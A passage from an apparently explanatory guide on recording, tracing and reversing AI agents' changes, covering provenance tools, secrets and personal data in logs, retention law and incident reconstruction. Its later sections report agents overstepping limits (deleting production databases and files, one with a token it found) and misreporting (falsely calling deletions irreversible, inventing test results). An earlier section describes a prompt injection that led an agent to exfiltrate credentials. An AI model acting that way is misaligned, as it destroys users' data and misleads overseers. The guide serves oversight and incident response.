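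PASS required such extensive changes to Linux that its developers couldn't keep up with new versions. CamFlow, which Pasquier, Moyer and colleagues (2017) presented in *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture*, uses the kernel's standard security checks. Its developers moved it to several new kernels in a few hours of work. CamFlow added 2% to the time to compile the Linux kernel and 11% to the running time of a simulated mail server, and it cut the speed of one database operation by 22%. But it lost data in Houssel and colleagues' heavy tests, so low overhead in ordinary use doesn't guarantee a complete graph.

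### Agent-Warden and links through files

*Agent-Warden* applies this approach to AI agents. Its eBPF probes put a marker on the agent's process and pass it on by four rules:

| Event | What happens to the marker |
|---|---|
| A marked process starts another | The new process inherits it |
| A marked process writes to a file | The file receives it and keeps it when renamed |
| A process reads a marked file | The process receives it |
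| A marked process ends | The process that started it receives it |

In each case, the receiver ends up marked if either it or the source was already marked. None of these rules removes a marker. Agent-Warden also sends each link to a separate program that builds the graph. It records only reads, writes and renames that succeeded.

The main test used a chain of events that an ordinary trace would lose. An agent started a script, which wrote a temporary file named `intermediate_config.tmp` and then renamed it `target_cpuinfo` with `mv`. A monitoring script that the agent had not started read the renamed file with `cat`, then wrote to `monitor.log`.

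The comparison trace came from Langfuse, a platform that records what an agent's application reports about itself. It contained the agent's own steps but not the path through the file to `monitor.log`, because a renamed file doesn't carry a trace identifier. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole path because the marker passed from the script to the file, from the file to `cat`, and back to the monitoring script when `cat` ended.

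The researchers ran the test 30 times for each combination of two marker storage methods and two computers, and found the complete chain in all 120 runs. This is good evidence that the rules work as designed. Because the test used one prepared chain, it doesn't show how many links Agent-Warden would miss or wrongly add during varied work.

To measure overhead, the researchers repeated a cycle of starting programs and reading, writing and renaming files 1,000 times. Agent-Warden added 0.2% or 1.1% to the running time on a fast desktop processor, depending on how it stored the markers, and 3.5% on a slower ARM processor.

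Agent-Warden doesn't follow data through pipes, which carry output directly between programs, or through memory-mapped files. Restarting the computer erases the markers on files, and running low on memory can erase them too. If the shop restarted its server overnight, a program that read `pricelist.csv` the next morning would not receive a marker. Agent-Warden also doesn't track network connections, so it can't link the script to the 1,200 database rows. To make that link, the shop needs the call number in the database transaction.

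### AgentSight and links to the model

Agent-Warden doesn't record what the model was asked or what it replied. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, describe a tool that does. AgentSight reads the traffic between agent and model at the point where the agent's software encrypts or decrypts it, and it also records system events. It then matches the two streams in three ways:

- **Process ancestry:** The agent, or a process descended from it, performed the action.
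- **Timing:** The action happened soon after a model response, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Arguments:** A file name, web address or command in the response also appears in the system event.

In the discount run, the text `./reprice.sh` and the timing would link the model's response to the start of the script. If the script wrote `pricelist.csv` two seconds later, outside the time window, process ancestry would still connect the write to the agent.

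In one case study, hidden instructions on a web page led a coding agent to send a system file containing account details to an outside server. AgentSight merged 521 events from the attack into 37, and a second model identified the actions as inconsistent with the agent's task. In three programming tasks, each run three times, AgentSight increased the running time by 0.4% to 4.9%, or 2.9% on average. Zheng and colleagues don't report how often AgentSight matched an action to the wrong response.

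An organization could use AgentSight to link a command to the response that prompted it, and Agent-Warden to follow the resulting files to programs outside the agent's process tree.

### Why coarse rules create too many links

A record that a process read one file and wrote another doesn't prove that the second came from the first. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painter used the paint and produced the painting, but most people wouldn't say that the painting derived from that paint.

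Like Flowsh, whole-system recorders tend to record every output as depending on everything the process has read so far. According to *ProTracer* (2016), this creates too many false causal links.

Suppose one long-running process reads 50 files and writes 20. It works in ten rounds, reading five files and then writing two each time, and each output really comes from two of the five files in its round. The number of links depends on how much the recorder knows:

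| What the recorder knows | Calculation | Links |
|---|---|---|
| The process read 50 files and wrote 20 | 50 × 20 | 1,000 |
| The order of the reads and writes | 2 × (5 + 10 + … + 50) | 550 |
| Each round is a separate job | 10 × 5 × 2 | 100 |
| The two sources of each output | 20 × 2 | 40 |

With the coarsest rule, 960 of the 1,000 links are false. If another process then reads all 20 outputs, everything it writes appears to depend on all 50 original files.

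The shop's query has the same problem. The script used the old versions of all 1,200 rows, so a search for the causes of row 5310 also returns the other 1,199 old prices. Across the whole table, this gives 1,200 × 1,200 = 1.44 million possible links between old and new prices. Only 1,200 are real, and the row events identify them.

Agent-Warden's fourth rule can create false links in a similar way. If an employee displays `pricelist.csv` with `cat`, the employee's shell receives the marker when `cat` ends. Every file the shell writes afterward will appear connected to the agent.

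Models add another form of this problem, because any earlier message still in the conversation could have influenced the next tool call. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) links each argument of a call only to the user's request or to the earlier calls that supplied its value. If the agent copies a file path from one result into a later command, the graph links those two calls. These links are much more useful than a link to the whole conversation, though they may miss information the model used without copying it.

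### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to divide a long-running process into smaller units of work. Lee, Zhang and Xu tested this in *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* on a computer where a user had visited 11 websites and received 14 emails. A link in one email led to a malicious program. The standard graph of the attack had 354 edges, including connections from the browser to more than 200 sources. Their system, BEEP, reduced the graph to 23 edges and kept the path from the email to the program.

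BEEP finds the loop in which a program handles one request or event after another and treats each pass as a unit. It also records when work passes from one unit to another. It slowed programs by less than 1.4% and enlarged the log by 12.28% on average. Preparation is a larger burden, since someone has to run each program on training examples and then modify its executable file.

Dividing the work in the wrong place can remove the true cause from the graph. Taser, an earlier system, starts a new segment whenever a process reads from the network. On the same attack, it reduced the graph to 145 edges but lost the path back to the email.

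Another remedy is for programs to report which inputs they used for each output. CamFlow can attach such reports to its own graph, but adding this reporting to an existing program is hard. As an easier alternative, CamFlow can include a program's ordinary log messages, which help a person tell one request from another.

Filters can also shrink the graph. PASS has a utility that hides the history of a chosen file, such as the one listing attached disks, but keeps the full record. CamFlow can avoid recording unwanted items, which saves storage but makes the graph incomplete. According to Pasquier and colleagues, tracing where data came from requires every flow into it, while tracing where it went requires every flow out. A shop that tracks only what its agent wrote could trace where that data went but might miss the cause of a mistake that began in an employee's file.

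*Minos* (2026) used a team of language-model agents to decide which events to follow in a backward search. In 14 attack scenarios from five public datasets, it reconstructed attacks more accurately than earlier methods and with smaller graphs. A model may still discard a real cause, so the shop should keep the original graph and use this method to choose what to read first.

For most agents, the easiest step is to run each command in a new process with its own call number. Lee and colleagues note that short-running programs rarely cause this problem because they usually do one job.

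### Matching records when clocks or identifiers fail

The most reliable links use an exact identifier that appears in both records. If one tool returns a transaction number and a later call contains it, *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant* (2026) joins the two by exact match. It also joins a write to a named item with a later read of that item, which it describes as a lookup rather than an inference. The version identifier of the shop's upload allows the same kind of match.

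If clocks differ, the shop can estimate the difference from calls that both systems recorded. Suppose the harness sends a request at time *s* and receives the reply at time *r*, and the service records the request at time *t* on its own clock. The service must have acted between *s* and *r*, so its clock is ahead of the harness's by an amount *d* in this range:

*t* − *r* ≤ *d* ≤ *t* − *s*

A negative *d* means that the service's clock is behind. Here are two invented test messages to the chat service:

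| Sent | Reply received | Service's time | Service's clock is ahead by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:00:10 | 15:00:12 | 15:03:11 | 2 min 59 s to 3 min 1 s |
| 15:01:20 | 15:01:21 | 15:04:21 | 3 min 0 s to 3 min 1 s |

Both ranges must hold, so the service's clock is between 3 minutes and 3 minutes 1 second ahead of the harness's. A message the service recorded at 14:05:51 therefore arrived between 14:02:50 and 14:02:51 on the harness's clock, which fits the agent's announcement. This assumes nobody adjusted either clock between the announcement and the tests.

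Within one system, sequence numbers can record the order of events. *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (2018) describes a version of CamFlow that builds its graph inside the kernel, partly because it is easier to order events there than to reconstruct their order afterward.

If no identifier survives, the shop has to compare several details. CamFlow matches network packets on two machines by their addresses, ports, sequence numbers and other fields that normally stay the same. Some network devices rewrite addresses, and then an investigator may need to compare the packets' contents, times and approximate lengths. For an upload, the shop could compare the file's hash and name, the account and the time.

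Timing alone is weak evidence that two events are linked. In the browser attack that Lee and colleagues studied, the network connection closest in time to the malicious file's creation was to Google. The browser had 21 other connections active between visiting the malicious page and writing the file.

### Marking uncertain links

If a graph draws every link the same way, readers cannot tell an exact match from a guess. Several systems preserve part of this distinction. PASS separates what it observed from what users or applications added. Agent-Sentry labels a source "unknown" if its identifier matches nothing in the graph. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system that checks for all the expected records of an operation and lists any that are missing. It does not claim that one recorded step explains why the model chose another.

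The shop could give every edge one of four marks, along with the records and the rule that produced it:

| Mark | Basis | Example | Use in a repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | An exact identifier joins the two records | Row 5310 and call e4 | Can select items for reversal, after a check for later edits |
| Matched | Several details agree and only one candidate fits | An upload matched by hash, account and time | A person confirms it first |
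| Possible | A coarse rule allows the link | A file that the employee's shell wrote after displaying the price list | Guides the investigation only |
| Unknown | A record is missing | A change with no run number | Someone looks for other evidence |

If two candidates fit equally well, the shop should keep both edges and mark them "possible". A path is only as certain as its least certain edge, so a program that selects changes for automatic reversal should reject any path with a "possible" or "unknown" edge, even if every other edge has an exact match.

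## Handling secrets, personal data and retention periods in the logs

Records detailed enough to trace and reverse an agent's changes also contain passwords, customer details and private files. A command may include a password as an argument, and a tool may print one in its output. Before-images of a customer table contain names and addresses, and a saved copy of a configuration file includes any keys it contains. The old prices from the discount run are harmless, but `reprice.sh` needs a password to reach the database, and a system-call trace of the script may include that password.

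### Credentials found in agents' records

A few credentials left in stored agent logs can give an attacker access to other systems, as happened at Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, an attacker obtained an access key that the company had issued to Fireworks, a supplier that trained and ran models. The attacker used it to copy coding-agent traces, mostly from 2025, that Cursor was keeping for model training. Fewer than 0.05% of users outside the company's Privacy Mode had traces exposed. A small number of the traces contained unredacted credentials, which the attacker used to reach some of Cursor's business tools, then archived source code and customer support data. The attacker also used a credential stolen during the intrusion to publish a malicious copy of the Claude Code extension, which was available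 for about 11 hours and may have reached up to 5,000 users.

Agents also save credentials in files that few people think of as logs. When a user approves a command in Claude Code and chooses "don't ask again", Claude Code saves the whole command in a settings file. *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the example of a database command that begins `PGPASSWORD=geheim`, which stores the password in plain text. The security company Apiiro searched 104,185 public copies of these files and found 1,379 secrets in 1,122 of them, according to IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026). Older versions of files, shared settings and saved conversations brought the total to 2,539. Apiiro didn't test whether the secrets still worked. About one in ten files over 8 kilobytes contained a secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 of those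 under 500 bytes, so the risk grows as the file gets larger.

Secrets also commonly reach logs through printed output. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,022 skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent, and found leaks in 520. Among the skills that leaked by accident, debugging lines that printed a credential caused 1,007 of 1,371 problems. On an ordinary server, that output might go to a screen nobody reads, but an agent's harness adds it to the conversation and usually to the log.

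A leaked key needs to be replaced immediately as well as deleted from the log, because someone may already have a copy. *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that the security company Dragos sent AI providers nearly 2 million bait prompts and identified three breached providers. Thieves tested stolen AWS keys within hours. McDaniel, who also advises immediate replacement, works for GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding secrets, but the advice is sound regardless. Many people don't replace exposed keys immediately. A survey cited in *Agent Authenticator* (2026) found 24,008 secrets in public configuration files for MCP tools, and 2,117 of them were valid.

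### When a reversal restores erased data

Customer data is harder to handle than passwords, because a before-image is useful only if it holds the old value. Suppose the shop also asks its agent to delete the accounts of 40 customers who have asked the shop to erase their data. The agent deletes those 40 rows and, by mistake, 25 others.

Suppose an agent deletes 65 customers' rows from a shop's database, but the shop had agreed to erase only 40 of them. To restore the other 25, the shop needs before-images (copies of the rows as they were before deletion), which contain names and addresses. The log also holds before-images of the 40, so a program that reverses every deletion in the run would restore all 65 customers. If the log links each deletion to the request that authorized it, the program can skip the 40, but their data is still in the log.

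Several remedies exist, and they differ mainly in what they do to reversal:

| Remedy | What the log keeps | Can the shop still reverse the change? | What an erasure request requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction at capture | A placeholder such as `[EMAIL]` | No | Nothing, if the redaction caught every copy |
| Reference to a secret | A name and version, such as "payment key, version 6" | Yes, while the secret store keeps that version | Rarely applies, since few secrets are customer data |
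| One encryption key per person | Encrypted old and new values | Yes, until the shop destroys the key | Destroying that person's key |
| Separate stores | Metadata in the log, contents elsewhere | Yes, until the contents expire | Deleting the person's contents |

### Redaction and its costs

A redaction program finds and replaces patterns such as email addresses before the log is stored, which can also remove useful evidence. *Where the Evidence Lives* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran 240 simulated data workflows, 210 of them with a planted fault. In one, a filter returned 16 records belonging to customer B instead of the 64 requested for customer A. A diagnostic program read an exported trace, chose a correction and reran the workflow.

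With the full trace, all 210 faulty runs ended with the correct output. After pattern-based redaction, only 140 did, and 20 would have been correct without any repair. Redaction had replaced both names with placeholders, so the program could no longer check whether the records belonged to the requested customer.

The redaction also protected customers poorly. Email addresses survived in encoded forms, and an attacker with a list of 32 possible customers could identify the right one in 225 of the 240 runs. *scan-for-secrets 0.1* (Willison, 2026) presents a small tool that addresses part of this problem. It searches files for real keys supplied by the user and for common encodings of them. This is more reliable than guessing what a key looks like, but it finds only secrets the user already knows about.

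Xu and colleagues got much better results by replacing each identifier with a pseudonym that stayed the same throughout one run. All 210 faulty runs again ended correctly, and the attacker's matching program identified nobody. They wrote the pseudonym software for the same identifier formats they tested, so real data would probably leak more. An attacker who knew how many records each customer had could still identify the customer from row counts in 97 of the 240 runs, whichever of the 15 export methods the researchers used.

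These repairs relied on intact source data. An engineer can tell from a pseudonym that the agent used the wrong customer's row, but can't use it to restore a deleted address. The shop should therefore redact command text and printed output, use pseudonyms in traces it shares with outsiders, and keep real values in its protected before-images.

Some teams discard whole runs instead. *TrajLong* (2026), which describes a method for training models on records of real agent work, lists what the researchers screen out, including access tokens, private keys, database connection strings and payment-card numbers. They also drop any run that involves internal documents. The list is a good starting point for a redaction program. Dropping runs makes sense for training data, but dropping them from a change log would leave the shop unable to repair whatever those runs did.

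### Replacing secrets with references

Keeping a password out of the agent's reach is safer than removing it from the log afterwards. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) evaluates a design in which a vault, a separate program for storing secrets, stands between the agent and the service. The model works with a reference to the real key, which never enters its text, so the log also contains the reference instead of the key.

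References also work in before-images. If the agent replaces the payment key in a configuration file, the log can record the change as "version 6 to version 7". To reverse it, the shop points the file back to version 6, if the vault still has it. The repair program should first check that nobody has revoked version 6, because restoring a revoked key would stop payments and restoring a leaked one could do more harm.

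### One key per person

For customer rows, the shop can encrypt each person's values under a separate key:

1. Create a random key for each customer and keep it in a key store outside the log.
2. Encrypt the customer's old and new values with that key before writing the event.
3. Compute the event's hash from the encrypted values.
4. When the customer's data has to go, destroy the key and every backup of it.

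In the example, the shop destroys 40 keys. Nobody can then read the 40 before-images they encrypted, but the shop can still decrypt and restore the other 25 rows.

Destroying a key doesn't change the encrypted values in the event, so all the hashes in the log's chain still match, and an auditor can verify them without any keys. If the shop had deleted the values instead, the chain would have broken at the first deletion.

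The events must not also contain an ordinary hash of the unencrypted value, because someone could recover a phone number by hashing every possible number until one matched. At a billion attempts a second, trying all ten-digit numbers takes 10 seconds. Hashing the encrypted value instead avoids this.

Key destruction has practical limits. One saved file may hold data about 300 customers, and the shop can't encrypt it under 300 keys without splitting it up. The database's own transaction log and the raw CDC stream contain unencrypted rows, so the shop has to let those expire quickly. Destroying a key also doesn't erase decrypted rows that someone has already exported.

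The agent must not be able to destroy keys. Otherwise it could make its own mistakes permanent, for instance by treating the 25 wrongly deleted customers as if they had also requested erasure. Before anyone destroys keys, a person should check the list of keys against the actual erasure requests.

### Separate stores

The shop can also store metadata, such as the time, run and row number, separately from commands, file copies and old values. It can then give fewer people access to those commands, copies and values, and delete them sooner. Once they are deleted, the shop can still see from the log that run 41 changed row 5310, but it can't use the log to restore the price. The metadata needs protection too, as the row counts in Xu and colleagues' test show.

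### How LEDGER stops deleted data from returning

Erased data can come back when a program rebuilds its state from older records. *LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in an agent's memory, which stores facts from earlier sessions. Suppose the memory records that a service's database was PostgreSQL 14 and later PostgreSQL 16, and the user asks the agent to forget which database the service uses. LEDGER erases the current value, the past values and any disputed ones. It keeps a tombstone, which records that something was deleted but not what it was.

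A version named LEDGER+EP also stores raw turns, the original messages and tool results, so that the agent can search them. On deletion, it removes these turns:

- turns from which LEDGER took one of the erased values
- any other turns in which such a value appears
- turns from before the request that explicitly name the deleted property
- model messages and tool calls from before the request that name the item concerned, such as the payments service

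It then blocks the identifiers of the removed turns, so a replay after a crash can't take them in again.

Islam and colleagues tested memory systems with 512 questions about simulated coding projects in which users had asked the agent to forget some facts. When a deletion request only described the fact, a system that replayed the whole history sent deleted values to the model for 46 questions. Mem0, an existing memory system, did so for 18, though it might have done better with a different setup. The researchers' own LEDGER and LEDGER+EP never did, but the researchers also wrote the test. Each of the five sets of projects had only four to seven deletions, so the test could easily have missed rare failures.

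LEDGER can still miss a turn if the model never extracted the fact from it and the turn doesn't name the deleted property. The broad rules may also remove useful turns, and Islam and colleagues didn't measure that loss. Deletion doesn't affect earlier snapshots, saved model responses or run logs, so the operator has to clear those separately.

The shop can use the same idea in its repairs by keeping a list of the customer numbers of erased records, without names or addresses, and checking it before every reversal, replay or backup restore. It has to keep the list longer than any copy that could restore an erased record.

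### What the law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets the main limits for a shop that handles the data of people in the European Union. Article 5 allows the shop to keep data that identifies people only as long as its purposes require. Repairing an agent's mistakes can be such a purpose, but the shop must be able to justify the period it chooses. Article 17 gives people the right to have their data erased in several situations, such as when the shop no longer needs the data or when they withdraw the consent it relied on. The shop must act without undue delay, and Article 12 normally gives it one month to tell the person what it has done.

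The right to erasure has exceptions, so a company may keep data it needs to meet a legal obligation or to bring or defend a legal claim. Encrypted values are still personal data while the key exists. The GDPR doesn't mention destroying the key, so the shop should get legal advice before treating that as erasure.

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires some logs to be kept. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply and use these systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such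 as medical devices.

An agent that discounts clearance products is unlikely to count as high-risk, but one that ranks job applicants generally would. For high-risk systems, the Act requires logs of events that help people spot risks and monitor the system. It doesn't require before-images, so a company could meet its logging duty and still be unable to reverse the agent's changes.

A court can override a deletion schedule. In May 2025, a federal court in New York hearing The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted. Days later, the court refused to narrow the order, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered consumer chats and most API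 customers' data, including content the company normally removes within 30 days. It didn't affect customers with a zero-retention agreement, because OpenAI had never stored their data.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's duty to keep new logs on September 26, 2025. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to a list of news websites. A company may also have to hand over the logs it stores. In March 2026, the court told OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

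The shop therefore needs a way to pause deletion for chosen runs, customers or dates. The pause has to cover keys as well, since destroying a key would make a preserved record unreadable.

### A retention schedule

To choose its periods, the shop can look at how long past mistakes went unnoticed. In this invented review, it finds 40:

| Noticed within | Mistakes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 20 | 50% |
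| 7 days | 32 | 80% |
| 30 days | 38 | 95% |
| 85 days | 40 | 100% |

The shop also allows 14 days to investigate and repair each mistake. Covering every mistake in the review therefore requires keeping logs for 85 + 14 = 99 days, which the shop rounds up to 100. Covering 95% requires 44 days, rounded up to 45, and covering 80% requires 21. These percentages are probably too high, because the review can't include mistakes that nobody has noticed.

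Suppose the agent makes 200 runs a day, with 20 shell commands in each. At 62.5 kilobytes per system-call trace, the median that Wu and colleagues measured, the traces take up 250 megabytes a day. The other volumes are invented:

| Record | Per day | Kept for | Total stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event metadata | 10 MB | 400 days | 4 GB |
| Old and new product values | 5 MB | 400 days | 2 GB |
| Old and new customer values, encrypted per person | 15 MB | 100 days | 1.5 GB |
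| Copies of changed files | 1,000 MB | 45 days | 45 GB |
| Prompts, commands and outputs, after redaction | 400 MB | 45 days | 18 GB |
| System-call traces | 250 MB | 21 days | 5.25 GB |

The retention schedule needs about 76 gigabytes of storage. Keeping everything for 400 days would need 672 gigabytes, which is still cheap. The stronger reason for the shorter periods is the damage a thief could do with a year of prompts and file copies, as happened with Cursor's old traces.

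Product prices contain no personal data, so the shop can keep them long after deleting the customer values. It can also keep the pricing file longer, since the file is small and would otherwise be deleted after 45 days. If the shop keeps database backups for a year, a list of erased customers kept for 400 days will outlast them. Cloud providers set their own retention periods for audit logs, so the shop has to copy any entries it wants to keep longer.

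The shop can test the schedule with an invented customer. It creates the account, has the agent change the address, and then carries out an erasure request. A search for the email address, in plain and encoded forms, should then find nothing in the event log, file copies, traces or exports. Next, the shop uses a test machine to restore a backup made before the erasure. The repair program should remove the customer again.

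## Reconstructing an incident: the agent's account against the records

Asking the agent is the quickest way to get an account of an incident, but that account may be wrong about what the agent changed, why it did so, or whether anyone can undo it. An investigator should check each claim in it. In their database study, Kaya and colleagues measured damage by comparing each database before and after a trial, and never counted the agent's account as evidence.

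### The procedure

1. Stop the agent and everything it started. Revoke its credentials and end its processes, because a script can keep running after someone closes the chat window. If a database transaction is still open, ending it cancels its changes. Leave the machine on and write as little as possible to its disk, since new data can overwrite deleted files that recovery software might have restored.
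2. Preserve the records, beginning with those that expire first. Some last only minutes, like the dropped tables that ClickHouse keeps, and others last weeks or months. Save the agent's conversation before the harness shortens it. Hash each copy, so that anyone can check later that it hasn't changed.
3. Put every record on one clock. Convert the times to one time zone and correct for any clock that runs fast or slow, but keep the original times too.
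4. List every claim in the agent's account, with one action, item or number on each line. Keep the exact wording and the question that prompted it. Include any claim that nothing else changed or that recovery is impossible, because people act on those.
5. Test each claim against a record that the agent didn't write, such as the database's row events or a provider's audit log. The agent's commit messages, code comments and ticket updates don't qualify, because they are part of its account. Then go through the recorded changes and note any that the account leaves out.
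6. Mark each claim as confirmed, contradicted or open. If no record bears on a claim, it stays open, however plausible it sounds.

Damage can continue after the agent's session ends. In one of Kaya and colleagues' trials, an agent that had to free disk space set Kafka, a system that stores streams of messages, to keep an audit log for four days instead of seven. By default, Kafka removes expired data within five minutes, so an investigator who only closed the session could soon lose up to three days of the log. The first step should therefore include a search for new settings and scheduled jobs.

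Suppose the shop asks its agent about run 41 and the agent replies: "I cut the prices of the 200 clearance products by 10%, uploaded the new price list and announced the sale. I used the pattern `clear%` to catch misspelled tags. No other products changed."

| Claim | Record the agent did not write | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It changed 200 products and no others | Row events for run 41, which cover 1,200 products | Contradicted |
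| Each price fell by 10% | Old and new values in the same events | Confirmed, after rounding |
| It uploaded the new price list | Cloud audit entry with the new version identifier | Confirmed |
| It announced the sale | The message in the chat service | Confirmed |
| It used the pattern `clear%` | The harness's copy of the file edit | Confirmed |
| It wanted to catch misspelled tags | None | Open |

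Most of the reply is true, which makes the false claim easy to miss. The reply also omits that the script moved the previous price list to an archive folder and deleted a temporary file, both of which a kernel record of file changes would show.

### Replit: the rollback that worked

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit, which hosts such projects. He reported that the agent deleted his production database during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. According to Vanlightly, the agent told him that a rollback was impossible and the data was gone forever. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got his data back.

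The rollback worked, which proved that the agent was wrong to say recovery was impossible. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have given up on data he could still restore. Anyone told that recovery is impossible should check with the company that runs the platform and, if possible, restore the data to a separate copy first, so that a failed attempt doesn't cause more damage.

Lemkin's posts are the main source for what the agent wrote. It is unclear why it wrote that a rollback was impossible. The rollback feature was part of Replit's platform, so the agent may have had no information about it, but that is a guess.

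### PocketOS: two sides of a deletion

PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, lost its production database on April 24, 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry. An agent in the Cursor code editor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a task in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for testing. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, and its hosting provider, Railway, both published accounts.

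In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab reproduces the request that caused the damage. The agent had found an access token on the user's machine and used it to call `volumeDelete` on the storage volume that held the production database. The token gave access to everything in the customer's Railway account. Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo such a deletion, but its API deleted the volume immediately.

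Crane then asked the agent why it had done this. In the copy of his post saved on Readwise, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether other environments shared the volume. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) quotes another part of the reply, in which the agent called the deletion irreversible and said it had been trying to fix a credential mismatch. The agent also listed safety rules it had broken. According to HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database*, Crane found those rules consistent with Cursor's documented instructions and his project's own rules.

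| Claim | Who made it | Evidence from outside the agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted a production volume | Crane and the agent | The request that Abdelwahab reproduces | Confirmed |
| It had rules against destructive actions | The agent | Crane's comparison with the written rules | Confirmed by Crane |
| It guessed that only staging would be affected | The agent | None | Open |
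| It wanted to fix a credential mismatch | The agent | Abdelwahab describes a similar motive but gives no separate evidence | Open |
| The deletion was irreversible | The agent | Railway recovered the data | Contradicted |
| The deletion destroyed the recent backups | Crane | Railway's description of its backups | Contradicted |

Crane had good reason to believe, mistakenly, that his newest usable copy was three months old. He quoted Railway's own documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, but that Railway also keeps off-site disaster backups for every customer. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Crane announced on April 27 that Railway had recovered the data. An investigator who had relied on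 the agent, Crane or the dashboard would have recorded a permanent loss.

Abdelwahab works for Railway, which had an interest in blaming the agent, but his statement also admits faults in Railway's API and tokens. He explains that the API treated the request like any other authenticated call. Railway's log alone may therefore not show whether an agent or a person sent the request, so the records on Crane's side are important.

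The reported length of the outage shows why a common timeline matters. Mallett gives it as 30 hours, but Crane had written that more than 30 hours had passed and Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. The figure probably covers only the time from the deletion to Crane's post, and the data came back later.

### Claude Code: a quick and partly accurate admission

In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The most detailed account is Antipov's *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (2026). The developer had asked the agent to refresh a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing repairs. The existing script couldn't do this, so the agent wrote a new one that would first delete the old mirror.

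That mirror contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk. According to the developer's analysis, the script followed the junctions and deleted the files in the folders they led to, but left the junctions themselves in place. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) adds that the agent had already completed ten repair tasks without trouble and had instructions to leave the original working environment unchanged.

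After the script finished, the agent told the developer to stop and read its message, and admitted, "I broke something" (Fadilpašić, 2026). It said so without being accused, and the admission was broadly correct, but it came too late to save any files.

The number of lost files is less certain than it looks. The script's log counted 55,550 deletions, of which 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the developer attributed the rest to the live project:

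55,550 − 7,332 = 48,218.

The agent wrote the script that both made the deletions and produced the count. If the script counted attempts instead of successful deletions, the total would be too high. InternetUA reports that Git's index, its list of tracked files, survived although the stored contents were gone. The developer could compare that list with the files still on the disk to get a separate count, though this would omit any files Git didn't track. Windows can also keep a journal of file changes, but newer entries eventually replace old ones, so the journal would be among the first records to copy.

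Antipov found no independent confirmation of the scale of the loss, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the developer's Reddit post has since disappeared. Other articles add little evidence because they repeat the same story. For example, SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the Git history as unrecoverable, but its source is TechRadar. Reddit users suggested recovery software and Windows shadow copies, which are snapshots of a disk. Until someone reports trying these, I would treat whether the loss is permanent as an open question, especially since similar claims proved false in two other cases.

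### What 290 public reports show

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the paper that introduced the YoloFS file system, also includes a study of 290 public reports about agents misusing files. The researchers collected reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues, 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the US National Vulnerability Database. They covered 13 agent products, led by Claude Code with 97 reports and Codex with 61. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user explicitly asked for the destructive action.

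They read 100 reports themselves to define the labels for impact and cause. An agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers compared its labels with their own on the first 100. They also reviewed its output and refined the definitions. The full set contains 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. The impact figures below cover only the incidents and attacks, and each percentage leaves out reports where the answer was unknown:

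| Question | Findings |
|---|---|
| How did the agent react? | 68% carried on as if nothing had gone wrong; 21% recognized the harm and apologized; 11% gave a false account |
| When did the user notice? | 83% immediately; 10% later; 8% remained unaware |
| Could the user recover? | 31% easily; 29% with substantial effort; 17% lost some data permanently; 23% lost all the affected data |

The false accounts included invented test results and recovery steps, and a claim to have fixed every bug when the agent had fixed none. An agent that carries on without noticing an error can produce an equally misleading report, as when one wrote "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file.

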